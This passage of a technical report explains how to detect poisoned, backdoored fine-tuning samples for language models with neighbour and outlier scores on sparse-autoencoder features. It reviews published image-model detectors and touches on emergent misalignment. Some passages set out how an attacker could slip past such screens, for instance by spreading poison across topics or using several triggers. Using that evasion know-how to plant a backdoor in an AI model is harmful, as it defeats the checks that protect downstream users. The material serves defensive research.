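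$$w_i = \ln\frac{N}{df_i}, \qquad J_w(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_x \cap S_y} w_i}{\sum_{i \in S_x \cup S_y} w_i}$$

*N* is the number of samples, and $df_i$ is the number of those samples on which feature *i* is active. A feature active on every sample has weight zero. In a set of 10,000 samples, a feature active on 2,000 has weight 1.61, and one active on 50 has weight 5.30.

Rarity weighting can make a harmless sample look isolated because of a few accidental features. A feature that fires on only one sample gets the highest weight, 9.21, and since no other sample shares it, it only lowers that sample's overlaps. Dropping features active on fewer than about ten samples removes most of this noise at little risk, because the fine-tuning attacks described earlier needed at least 20 poisoned samples.

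The evidence for weighting features by rarity is mixed. Mack and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings at one layer. The best combination for the model's own sparse features included rarity weights, but the best for SAE features did not. Both used the maximum over tokens rather than the last token. Weighting also does little when the trigger adds only one feature to a large pattern. In the earlier example with 800 of 1,200 features shared, one extra feature of weight 5.30 among ordinary ones of weight 1.61 lowers the overlap only to 66.5%.

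Cosine similarity uses the strengths of the features. For two rows of strengths *p* and *q*, it is

$$\cos(p,q) = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\|p\|\,\|q\|}$$

Cosine similarity compares the proportions between features and ignores each row's overall size. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a cosine score generally separated backdoored behaviour more sharply than a score based on raw distance, though that method compares two models and does not use sparse features. The defender should first divide each feature by its usual spread, as with any comparison of strengths. For on/off patterns, the formula reduces to the number of shared features divided by the square root of $|S_x||S_y|$.

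### A constructed example

In an invented example, a dataset has 10,000 samples, 50 of them poisoned. Two clean samples on the same topic have 40 active features each and share 30. Each of these ordinary features is active on 2,000 samples. The trigger adds ten features to each poisoned sample, and these are active only on the 50 poisoned samples.

The two clean samples have an overlap of 30/(40 + 40 − 30), or 0.60. Weighting does not change this, because all their features are equally common. A poisoned sample has 50 features and still shares 30 with a clean neighbour, so the unweighted overlap is 30/60, or 0.50. With weights it becomes

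$$\frac{30 \times 1.61}{50 \times 1.61 + 10 \times 5.30} = \frac{48.3}{133.5} = 0.36$$

Two poisoned samples on the same topic share the ten trigger features as well as the 30 ordinary ones. Their unweighted overlap is 40/60, or 0.67, and their weighted overlap is

$$\frac{30 \times 1.61 + 10 \times 5.30}{133.5} = \frac{101.3}{133.5} = 0.76$$

| Pair on the same topic | Jaccard | Weighted Jaccard | Cosine (on/off) |
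|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and clean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Poisoned and clean | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Poisoned and poisoned | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Real numbers are likely to be less favourable to the defender than these. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured Jaccard overlaps for prompts from two jailbreak methods, which craft prompts to get past a model's refusals. Across three models, prompts from the same method had average overlaps of 0.26 to 0.46, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.19. Their overlap with a random comparison set averaged 0.03 to 0.14.

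If clean samples on one topic shared only 21 of their 40 features, their overlap would be 0.36, which is within the measured range. Ten trigger features would then lower the unweighted overlap to 0.30. This drop is less than half the smallest standard deviation in the study. Averaging over several neighbours reduces the noise, but less than averaging independent measurements would, because every pair contains the same sample.

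### Neighbours by topic or by activations

The defender's main choice is whether to pick neighbours by topic or by activation patterns. In the constructed example, a poisoned sample scores lower than a clean one when neighbours are picked by topic, and higher when they are picked by activation patterns.

To choose neighbours by topic, the defender computes a text embedding of each request, which is a list of numbers from a separate model trained to give similar lists to texts on similar subjects. The defender uses these embeddings to find each sample's neighbours, then uses activation patterns to measure how well the sample agrees with them. If the 50 poisoned samples are spread evenly over the topics, each neighbour of a poisoned sample has a 49 in 9,999 chance of being poisoned too, so ten neighbours include 0.05 poisoned samples on average. The poisoned sample's average weighted overlap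 is therefore about 0.36, compared with 0.60 for a clean sample.

To choose neighbours by activations, the defender takes the ten samples whose activations overlap most with those of the sample being scored. A poisoned sample's ten neighbours may all be poisoned, because poisoned samples overlap more with each other (0.76) than with clean samples (0.36). Its average overlap is then 0.76, above the clean average, so a defender who looked only for unusually low scores would miss all 50 poisoned samples.

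Whether a poisoned sample's nearest neighbours are also poisoned depends on the similarity measure. Suppose the attacker has spread the poisoned samples over unrelated topics, so that any two share fewer than 30 ordinary features. Under plain Jaccard overlap, a poisoned sample is closer to another poisoned sample than to a clean one on its own topic only if the two poisoned samples share at least 24 ordinary features. With rarity weights, six are enough. Two randomly chosen samples in the example share about eight, since each has 40 features and each feature is active on a fifth of the dataset. Rarity weighting would therefore make poisoned samples neighbours across topics, while plain Jaccard would leave each one among clean samples on its own topic.

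This calculation should not be trusted too far, because precision was low even with the best settings in the retrieval test by Mack and colleagues. One reason for the discrepancy may be that the example gives every pair of the same kind the same overlap. Real overlaps vary, and an activation search picks out the highest. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a clean sample has 500 others on its topic to choose from. Its ten best matches then average about 0.84 instead of 0.60. A poisoned sample has only 49 other poisoned samples to choose from, and its ten best matches average about 0.81 without weights and 0.90 with them. Without weights, the clean sample now scores slightly higher than the poisoned one. With weights, the poisoned sample still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 0.16 to 0.06. Topic neighbours avoid this problem because the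 embedding selects them without regard to their overlap.

Choosing neighbours by topic requires an embedding that does not respond to the trigger. Embedding the response along with the request could group poisoned samples together because they share the planted behaviour, so embedding the request alone is safer. If the trigger is itself a topic or a style, even the request's embedding may group them. An attack confined to one ordinary topic is less of a problem. If all 50 poisoned samples were among 500 requests about databases, about one of a poisoned sample's ten topic neighbours would also be poisoned, and its score would still be low.

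The embedding used to choose neighbours should not also serve as the evidence of poisoning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a trial of three text anomaly detectors, including one that turns dense text embeddings into sparse features, on poisoned fine-tuning data. The researchers applied each detector to requests, responses and request-response pairs, and set the cut-off to flag 2% of the examples, matching the original poisoning fraction. The poisoned samples were hard to detect because they read like ordinary examples from the same field. A screen needs the model's activations to have any chance of detecting more than these text detectors did.

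In published tests, some poisoned samples lay apart from the rest of the data and others were packed tightly together, so using both methods and keeping their scores separate is sensible. Averaging the scores would let a low topic score offset a high activation score.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour and local outlier factor

Average overlap is the simplest score. Two other scores come from outlier detection, the search for unusual points in data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used both to look for poisoned samples in the training data of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions.

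The distance between two samples is one minus their weighted overlap. The distance from a sample *x* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, written *k*-dist(*x*), is large if *x* is isolated and small if it is in a tight group.

On its own, this distance is unfair to varied topics. Clean database requests might lie 0.40 apart and clean recipes 0.70 apart. A poisoned database request at 0.64 from its neighbours would then look less isolated than an ordinary recipe. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing a sample's distance with those of its neighbours. Huang and colleagues used a simplified version:

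$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y \in N_k(x)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(x)}{k\text{-dist}(y)}$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of *x*. The ordinary recipe scores 0.70/0.70, or 1. The poisoned database request, if its neighbours are clean, scores 0.64/0.40, or 1.6.

The original local outlier factor smooths the distances first. It uses the reachability distance, which is the larger of $d(x,y)$ and *k*-dist(*y*), and averages it over the neighbours:

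$$r_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y \in N_k(x)} \max\big(k\text{-dist}(y),\, d(x,y)\big), \qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y \in N_k(x)} \frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(y)}$$

The maximum prevents very small distances between near-identical samples from producing extreme ratios. The price is an extra round of neighbour calculations.

Both versions can fail on a tight group of poisoned samples. In the constructed example with ten activation neighbours, every neighbour of a poisoned sample is also poisoned and has the same *k*-dist of 0.24. The simplified factor is then exactly 1, the same as for an ordinary sample. The plain distance would still distinguish the poisoned samples, since 0.24 is well below the clean value of 0.40. To correct for varied topics without missing such groups, the defender can compare each sample's activation score with the scores of its topic neighbours, most of which should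 be clean.

### How many neighbours

Suppose *m* poisoned samples form a tight group, so that the nearest *m* − 1 activation neighbours of each are the other poisoned samples. The *k*-th neighbour is then poisoned if *k* is less than *m* and clean otherwise. A small *k* therefore makes the group look unusually dense, and a large *k* makes each member look isolated.

For average overlap the change is gradual, and there is a value of *k* at which the signal disappears. Let *f* be the poisoned share of a poisoned sample's neighbours, and let *t* be the combined weight of the ten trigger features, measured in ordinary features. Then *t* is 10 without rarity weights and 32.9 with them. If the clean neighbours are all on the same topic, the poisoned sample's average overlap is

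$$\frac{30 + f\,t}{50 + t}$$

This equals the clean value of 0.60 when *f* = 0.60, whatever the value of *t*. The score therefore can't separate poisoned samples from clean ones when the poisoned share of the neighbours equals the normal overlap between clean neighbours, even with more trigger features or heavier weights. With 49 companions, this happens at *k* = 49/0.60, or about 82.

| *k* | Poisoned share of neighbours | Average overlap | Weighted average overlap |
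|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 49 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 82 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 25% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 10% | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The simplified local outlier factor also needs *k* to be well above *m*. At *k* = 60, the factor is only 1.11, even though the list of neighbours includes 11 clean samples. At *k* = 200, it is 1.45.

The defender does not know *m* but can estimate a lower limit from the size of successful attacks. Fine-tuning attacks have needed at least 20 poisoned samples, and often 50 or more, so *k* = 10 should be below *m* for any single-trigger attack that works. *k* = 10 is therefore a reasonable choice when using activations to look for dense groups. An attacker who used several triggers could form smaller groups.

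No such fixed value exists for finding isolated samples by activations, because *m* has no firm upper limit. The defender can try several values, such as 10, 40, 160 and 640, and look for samples whose scores change more than those of their topic neighbours. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to classifiers, flagging a sample if the most common label among its *n* nearest neighbours differs from the most common label among its 2*n* nearest. Without labels, the defender can compare the average overlaps. In the constructed example, a poisoned sample's weighted average falls from 0.76 at *k* = 40 to about 0.60 at *k* = 80, while a clean sample's barely changes.

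Classifiers also allow a simple rule for choosing a large *k*, which is to set it to the number of examples in each class. This is the default for deep k-nearest-neighbour filtering, and *SAGE* follows it in its comparison of defences. Poisoned samples would then have to make up a large part of a class to win the vote. Free-form data has no classes, so the closest equivalent to class size is the number of samples on a topic.

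Another solution is to compare each sample only with others in a random batch, as Huang and colleagues did. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned sample in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one, in which case all its neighbours are clean. When they raised the poisoned share of a batch from 0.1% to 12.5%, the *k*-th neighbour distance of the poisoned samples fell sharply, while that of the clean samples hardly changed. In batches of 2,048, detection by distance or by the simplified outlier factor stayed fairly stable for *k* from 16 to 256.

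In the constructed example, a poisoned sample would share a batch of 1,000 with about five other poisoned samples instead of 49, so with *k* = 16 its neighbours would include clean samples. But batching also thins out the clean data, so a harmless topic with 20 samples would have about two in each batch, and they would look isolated. Repeating the search with different batches doesn't fix this, because the topic is sparse in nearly all of them.

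Choosing *k* is easier for topic neighbours. If the poison is spread evenly, its share of the neighbours does not depend on *k*, and a larger *k* averages out more noise. But once *k* exceeds the number of samples on the topic, the list includes unrelated samples, which have low overlaps with everything. Values of 20 to 50 seem reasonable, though no published test supports a particular number.

### The procedure step by step

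The procedure below combines these choices. The suggested settings follow from the arithmetic above and are starting points.

1. **Remove exact duplicates.** Keep one copy of each sample and record how many there were. Duplicates would otherwise become one another's neighbours with an overlap of 1.
2. **Record the patterns.** Run every sample through the same model and SAE, and store one row of active features for the request and one for the response.
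3. **Compute the weights.** Count the samples on which each feature is active, drop features active on fewer than about ten, and give each of the rest the weight ln(*N*/*df*).
4. **Find topic neighbours.** Embed each request with a separate text model and list the 20 to 50 samples with the most similar embeddings.
5. **Compute the topic score.** Average the weighted overlap between the sample's pattern and those of its topic neighbours.
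6. **Find activation neighbours.** List the samples with the highest weighted overlap, up to the largest *k* in use.
7. **Compute the activation scores.** Average the weighted overlap over the nearest 10, 40, 160 and so on, and keep each result.
8. **Adjust for the topic.** Compare each score with the scores of the sample's topic neighbours.
9. **Rank the samples.** List those with unusually low topic scores, unusually high activation scores at small *k*, or unusually large changes between values of *k*.

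For step 8, let $s(x)$ be any of the scores. The adjusted score is

$$z(x) = \frac{s(x) - \mathrm{median}\{s(y) : y \in N_{topic}(x)\}}{\mathrm{spread}\{s(y) : y \in N_{topic}(x)\} + \epsilon}$$

where the spread is the median distance of the neighbours' scores from their own median, and ε again prevents division by zero. Medians are preferable to means because one or two poisoned neighbours hardly move them.

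The defender does steps 5 to 9 separately for requests and responses. A sample that is unusual in both is more suspicious than one with an unusual request and a normal response, but a low score in either is a reason to inspect the sample.

### The cost of the search

An exact search compares every pair of samples, which means *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons for *N* samples. Comparing two sorted lists of 40 features takes up to 80 steps. The table gives the time for one processor core at a billion steps per second.

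| Samples | Pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 million | 4 seconds |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 7 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 11 hours |

Search time is proportional to the number of active features. A pattern that takes the maximum over a long sample can have thousands of them, which would make the search many times slower. An exact search is still practical for most fine-tuning sets, because recording the patterns takes far more computation. Running 100,000 samples of 500 tokens each through a model with 8 billion weights takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about two million times the number of steps in the table's second row.

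Storage is also manageable if the defender saves only the active features. The indices and strengths of 40 features take about 320 bytes, so 100,000 samples fit in 32 megabytes. Saving all 16,384 values for each sample would take 6.6 gigabytes. The defender should keep only the nearest neighbours of each sample, since a table of all 5 billion overlaps would take another 20 gigabytes.

An inverted index speeds up the exact search. It lists the samples on which each feature is active, so a search only needs to look at samples that share at least one feature with the query. In the constructed example, the lists for a clean sample's 40 active features hold 80,000 entries in total, while scanning the whole dataset takes up to 800,000 steps. Mack and colleagues cite this kind of search and smaller storage as advantages of sparse features over raw activations.

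Approximate methods save more time but miss some neighbours. MinHash, a standard method for Jaccard overlap, puts all features in a random order and records which of a sample's active features comes first. Two samples have the same record with a probability equal to their overlap. The defender can make 80 such records for each sample, arrange them in 20 groups of four, and compare only pairs that match on all four records in some group. The chance of comparing a pair with overlap *J* is

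$$1 - (1 - J^4)^{20}$$

This probability is 99% for the poisoned pairs in the example, which have an overlap of 0.67, and 0.3% for unrelated clean pairs, which have an overlap of 0.11. It is only 72% for a poisoned sample and a clean neighbour, which have an overlap of 0.50. When the search misses a close neighbour, a more distant sample takes its place, and the sample being scored looks more isolated than it is. The defender can correct most of these errors by running an exact search for the samples with the most extreme scores. For 1,000 samples in a dataset of 100,000, this takes only 100 million comparisons.

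Comparing each sample only with the others in its random batch reduces the computation further. Huang and colleagues scored about 2.3 million image-caption pairs in roughly 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, not counting the time to train the model that produced the representations.

### Filtering by features already known to be harmful

A defender who knows which features accompany harmful content can remove the samples closest to those features, without comparing samples with their neighbours. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* as a remedy for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of flawed data, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

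Their explanation is that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of some features overlap. If training pushes activations along the direction $d_{insecure}$ for insecure code, the change in another feature *j* is approximately

$$\Delta f_j \approx \alpha\, \langle d_j, d_{insecure} \rangle$$

where α is the size of the push and the angle brackets measure how far the two directions align. Features for toxic language that point in a similar direction also grow stronger. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity between features for insecure code and toxic features averaged 0.209, compared with 0.047 for features of secure code. The researchers note that this evidence is mainly correlational, because they did not move the features closer together or further apart to see whether behaviour changed.

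To find toxic features, they ran texts already rated very toxic or barely toxic through the model and took the 100 SAE features that correlated most strongly with the rating. They then ranked a mixture of secure and insecure code samples by closeness to those features, removed the closest half and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the rest. A separate language model judged the fine-tuned model's answers to a set of open questions.

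| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.70 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.77 |
| Language model chooses what to remove | 59 | 1.82 |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.76 |

The feature filter clearly beat random removal, so the SAE features carried useful information about which samples did harm. It beat the language-model filter by only two answers, too few to show that it prevents misalignment better. Even after the feature filter discarded half the data, 57 misaligned answers remained. A defender facing 250 poisoned samples among 100,000 would want a much more selective filter.

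The experiment involved no trigger, and the method suits a different problem from the neighbour screen. It requires labelled examples of the harm, so there is no reason to expect it to flag a backdoor that makes a model answer in German. *Watch the Weights* (2025) similarly objects that most activation-based methods, including those that use SAEs, need examples of the backdoor. A neighbour screen doesn't need them because it uses the dataset to define what is normal.

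Known features have the advantage that their score does not depend on how many poisoned samples there are or how closely they resemble one another, so there is no *k* to choose and no particular share of poisoned samples that the score would miss. Computation grows only linearly with the number of samples. In the database example, a defender who already had a feature for user input pasted into a command could rank every response by it. That ranking would also catch clean samples in which a programmer had made the same mistake by accident. The neighbour screen on the requests could then help separate the poisoned samples from the accidental mistakes, because only the poisoned samples would consistently pair the mistake with the year 2024.

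## What tests of neighbour and cluster methods have found

Researchers have often tested the idea behind the neighbour screen, that poisoned samples occupy unusual positions among a model's activations. Most of these tests used image models, and in every test the researchers recorded activations from a model already trained on poisoned data. Some researchers found the poisoned samples isolated, while others found them packed closely together.

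### Activation clustering

Researchers still use activation clustering, a method designed for classifiers, as a baseline. A traffic-sign classifier may label both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger sticker as "speed limit", but it relies on different features for each. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for that difference in the last hidden layer. They trained a network on the suspect data, recorded that layer's activations for every training sample and grouped the samples by label. They then reduced each sample's activations to ten numbers and split every class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle.

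Two of their three tests used images. In the first, they added a small pattern to handwritten digits and labelled each altered digit as the next one up. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so most of the signal came from what the network had learned. In the second test, they gave stop signs with a sticker the label "speed limit". Clustering separated the two groups perfectly with 15% and 33% of the samples poisoned. At 10% or less, the attack itself failed.

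In the third test, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, clustering again made no mistakes. This was an easy case, because every poisoned review contained the same odd string and had the wrong label.

K-means splits a clean class in two as readily as a poisoned one, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is suspicious. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

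- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, while most poisoned classes split 85/15. But a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, almost the same as the most uneven clean classes.
- **Tightness.** The silhouette score of a sample is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where *a* is its average distance to its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the other one. Clean classes averaged 0.07 to 0.11. Seven of ten poisoned classes averaged 0.15 or more, but two averaged only 0.09 and 0.10.
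- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new model without one cluster and uses it to classify the samples left out. The score is the number that receive their given label, divided by the number that receive the most common other label. Poisoned clusters scored 0.13 or less and clean ones 3.5 or more.

Retraining was the most reliable of the three and also the most expensive.

The researchers also checked whether varied clean data would confuse the method. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The method was still 99.9% accurate. They suggest that the network kept the activations for 7s and 8s close together because the two digits shared a label and it never had to distinguish them. This reasoning does not apply to a language model, which learned to distinguish recipes from database requests in pretraining, so two clusters of its activations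 could easily be two topics rather than clean and poisoned samples.

### FLARE and the choice of layer

Six years later, activation clustering did badly against a wider range of attacks. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) used it as a baseline for their own method, again on images. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the images poisoned. Their 22 attacks fell into three groups by the label the attacker gave the poisoned images. The table shows each method's recall.

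| Label on poisoned images | Attacks | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target label | 8 | Over 90% for six, 0% for two | 98–100% |
| The next label up | 7 | 0.04% or less | 96–100% |
| A random label | 7 | 0.7% or less | 81–100% |

Activation clustering missed two single-target attacks. One was a clean-label attack. The other blended a faint second image over the whole picture, the visual equivalent of a diffuse trigger.

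Hou and colleagues attribute many of the failures to using a single layer. In their plots of activations for a small patch trigger that changed each image's label to the next one, the poisoned images were separate from the clean ones at layers 6 and 10 but mixed with them deeper in the network. For other attacks, a different layer worked best, or hardly any single layer separated the two groups.

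FLARE therefore combines all the layers. An image network produces many feature maps at each layer, and each map is a grid showing how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. FLARE puts the maps on a common scale, takes the most unusual value from each one, and joins these values into one long row per image. It then compresses the rows and groups them by density. As the required density λ rises, loose clusters break up and tight ones survive. The stability of a cluster is the range of densities over which it stays whole:

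$$\kappa = \lambda_{end} - \lambda_{start}$$

FLARE divides the dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one, since poisoned images that share a trigger should cluster tightly. Because clean classes can also form tight clusters, FLARE first drops the last few layers, where the classes are furthest apart, so that most of the clean data groups together. For one attack, this step reduced the false positive rate from 20.15% to zero.

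FLARE's false positive rate never exceeded 0.3% across all 22 attacks on CIFAR-10. Its recall stayed high when Hou and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate to 2% in five of the attacks. They also tested it against an attack that adds correctly labelled images containing the trigger, to hide the separation between poisoned and clean samples. Recall was 92.1% in that test, with a false positive rate of 1.05%.

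The method is sensitive to the threshold that decides when to stop dropping layers. Results were almost identical for thresholds from 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.04, the false positive rate for the clean-label attack rose from near zero to 33.9%. At 0.05, the rate for the patch attack that used the next label up reached 40.7%. A defender with no samples already labelled as poisoned would not know which threshold was safe for a new kind of data.

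In its worst case, FLARE missed about 970 of 5,000 poisoned images, yet a network retrained on the remaining data responded to the trigger no more often than a clean network. A filter for language model fine-tuning data has to miss far fewer, since as few as 50 poisoned samples left in the data can plant a backdoor.

FLARE supports recording several layers in a neighbour screen. Its rule of keeping the most unusual value from each map resembles taking a feature's maximum over tokens. FLARE can't be copied exactly to most language models, because it puts values on a common scale using batch normalisation, which is common in image networks but which most language models lack. A defender could instead scale each feature by its usual spread over the dataset.

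### Isolated samples in CLIP, crowded samples in DIFT

Two later image studies seem to contradict each other. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found in *DIFT* (AAAI 2026) that poisoned images had abnormally dense neighbourhoods.

Huang and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on 2.3 million image-caption pairs, using ten attacks and poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of the pairs. With ResNet-50 as the image network, the distance to the 16th neighbour gave an AUROC of at least 0.967 for every attack. With ViT-B-16, which is built on the same transformer design as language models, the AUROC ranged from 0.692 to 0.997.

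The two weakest results came from attacks that the ViT model had learned poorly, with success rates of 19% and 36%. Poor learning can't fully explain these results, because the same distance score reached 0.985 for an attack that worked only 12% of the time.

To test whether filtering removed the backdoors, Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a variant of the local outlier factor, then retrained the ResNet-50 model on the rest. The success rate fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks, and to 9.6% and 15.0% for the other two. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, which the researchers attribute to the amount of junk in web data.

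The filter removed mostly clean data. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the dataset contained about 230 poisoned pairs, and the researchers deleted about 230,000 pairs to remove them. At the same deletion rate, a developer with 100,000 carefully written fine-tuning samples would lose 10,000, which they might not want to do.

Zhu and colleagues studied image-only contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. They used three training methods, three datasets and a poisoning rate of 1%. After each round of training, they measured every image's distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the whole training set and selected the images with the shortest distances.

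Some clean images are also crowded, so DIFT adds a second test that needs ten images known to be clean in each class. For a candidate image *x*, it computes the average distance to the clean images of each class and keeps the smallest of these averages:

$$\mathrm{MinDist}(x) = \min_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \|x - a_{i,j}\|$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the *j*-th known clean image of class *i*, and *n* is the number of these images per class. Unlike a crowded clean image, which is close to the known clean images of some class, a crowded poisoned image is far from those of every class. DIFT keeps the distant candidates on its list, repeats the test after later rounds until the list stops changing, and then adds images similar to those on the list.

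DIFT reduced the success rate of one attack on CIFAR-10 from 98–99% to 2.5% or less. This result reflects both detection and retraining. The network had already learned the backdoor by the time DIFT found the images, so DIFT also retrains the network to push those images' representations apart. Without this retraining, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time in one of the CIFAR-10 tests.

Huang and colleagues also write that poisoned samples are tightly clustered and far from the clean data, and DIFT's second test relies on that distance. The two studies contradict each other mainly because they measured neighbourhoods differently.

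| | CLIP study | DIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Where neighbours come from | Random batch of 2,048 pairs | Whole training set |
| Poisoning rate | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1% |
| Poisoned samples in that pool | 0.2 to 2 on average | About 500 on CIFAR-10 |
| Neighbour used | 16th | *k*-th, value not given in the main text |
| Stage of training | After all 30 rounds | After each round |
| Poisoned neighbourhoods | Sparse | Dense |

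A CLIP batch contains so few poisoned images that the 16th neighbour of each is almost always clean, while in DIFT the *k*-th neighbour of a poisoned sample is usually also poisoned unless *k* is very large. This is the sign flip expected from the earlier arithmetic, seen here in real data.

The batch alone does not determine whether poisoned samples are closer to their neighbours than clean samples or farther away. At DIFT's poisoning rate of 1%, a batch of 2,048 would contain about 20 poisoned images, so a poisoned image's 16th neighbour could also be poisoned but its 32nd could not. The stage of training is also unlikely to explain the difference, because FLARE relied on tight clusters of poisoned images after training had finished, and DIFT relied on them during training.

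This explanation fits less neatly with a result from Huang and colleagues, who report that their outlier scores still found poisoned images at poisoning rates of up to 10%. At 10%, a batch of 2,048 would contain about 205 poisoned images, and the 16th neighbour of each should be another poisoned image. A larger *k*, such as 256, would reach the clean data, but with *k* = 16 the result would need a different explanation.

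Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that poisoned samples form dense clusters. They derive an upper limit on the expected distance between two poisoned samples, and the limit falls as the poisoning rate rises. However, part of the limit doesn't depend on the poisoning rate, so the derivation doesn't prove that the samples end up close together, and the experiments are better evidence that they do.

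### A backdoor that nobody planted

In all these tests, the researchers chose and planted the backdoors themselves, and set the poisoning rates high enough for the attacks to work. A real backdoor might be harder to find, especially if the attacker knew about the screening.

Huang and colleagues found a possible backdoor that nobody had planted. They ranked the images in the original, unpoisoned dataset by outlier score and inspected the highest-scoring ones. Many were placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others, the possible backdoor, were similar pictures of birthday cakes with number-shaped candles. These all had the same caption, which appeared 798 times.

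The researchers tested whether models had learned the cakes as a trigger by searching for a small pattern that would make a model match any image to the birthday-cake caption. They found one that worked on 92.4% of test images in their own model, and another that worked on 98.9% in a public model trained on a larger dataset. These results suggest that the models had learned the trigger but don't prove it, because similar searches can also find patterns that fool models without a backdoor.

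The cakes also show that whether an image looks isolated depends on the pool it is compared with. With 798 copies among 2.3 million images, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.7 of them on average. Each cake therefore looked isolated within its batch, although the full dataset contained hundreds of close matches. A search of the whole dataset for isolated images would probably have missed them.

### TED and the limits of nearest-neighbour ranks

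Another group of methods checks inputs after deployment by comparing each one with a small set of clean examples at every layer. Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) makes this comparison using ranks. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how TED works and why it can fail. All the paper's tests used images.

Suppose a classifier labels an input as a ship, and the defender has 50 clean images, five from each of ten classes. At each layer, TED sorts the 50 images by their distance from the input and records the position of the first ship:

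$$R_\ell(x) = \min\{j : y(v_{(j)}) = c\}$$

Here *c* is the label that the classifier gave the input, $v_{(j)}$ is the *j*-th nearest clean image at layer ℓ, and *y* is that image's true label. An ordinary ship might have the ranks 1, 1, 1, 1 over four layers. A cat with a trigger might have 9, 6, 2, 1, because the network represents it as a cat in the early layers and as a ship only in the last. TED learns the typical rank sequences of clean images and flags inputs whose sequences do not fit.

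A rank records the order of the neighbours but not how far away they are. Suppose clean ship images lie within 10 of one another at some layer. A cat image with the trigger might lie 30 from the nearest ship and 31 from every other clean image. Its rank would be 1, the same as a real ship's, although it is much farther from the ships than they are from one another.

Le and colleagues argue that this is common because activations have so many dimensions. Clean activations fill only a thin part of the available space, and a poisoned one can move outside it and still have a ship as its nearest neighbour. In high dimensions, the nearest and farthest examples can also be almost equally distant, which makes their order less meaningful. The ranks are even less reliable when there are only a few clean examples per class.

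TED++ adds a limit on distance. At each layer, it uses the closest half of the examples in each class to estimate how widely that class's clean activations usually spread. This gives a radius around the clean data, which Le and colleagues picture as a tube. If the nearest ship lies beyond the radius, TED++ replaces the input's rank with the worst possible one, 50 in this example, so the triggered cat can no longer pass with a rank of 1.

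The table gives the average AUROC over nine attacks on ResNet-18. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | TED++, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

TED performs worse with fewer clean examples, and the drop is sharpest between five and two per class. With 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC was below 0.7 on only three of the nine attacks, so Le and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that it drops below 0.7 with fewer than 100. TED also has weaknesses that a shortage of clean examples doesn't explain. Even with 200 clean images, its AUROC was only about 0.75 on two attacks.

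TED++ did not always beat other methods. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED scored higher than TED++ on two attacks, including one that blends a second image over the picture (0.992 against 0.921). On a harder dataset with 200 classes, a method that doesn't use neighbours beat TED++ on three of four attacks, but scored only 0.335 on the fourth, where TED++ scored 0.792.

A neighbour screen should keep the distances as well as the list of neighbours, because every sample has ten nearest neighbours, even one that resembles nothing else in the dataset. Average overlap and distance to the *k*-th neighbour both reflect how close the neighbours are, but a score based only on whether they share a topic would discard that information, as TED does.

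### A detector tested on language models

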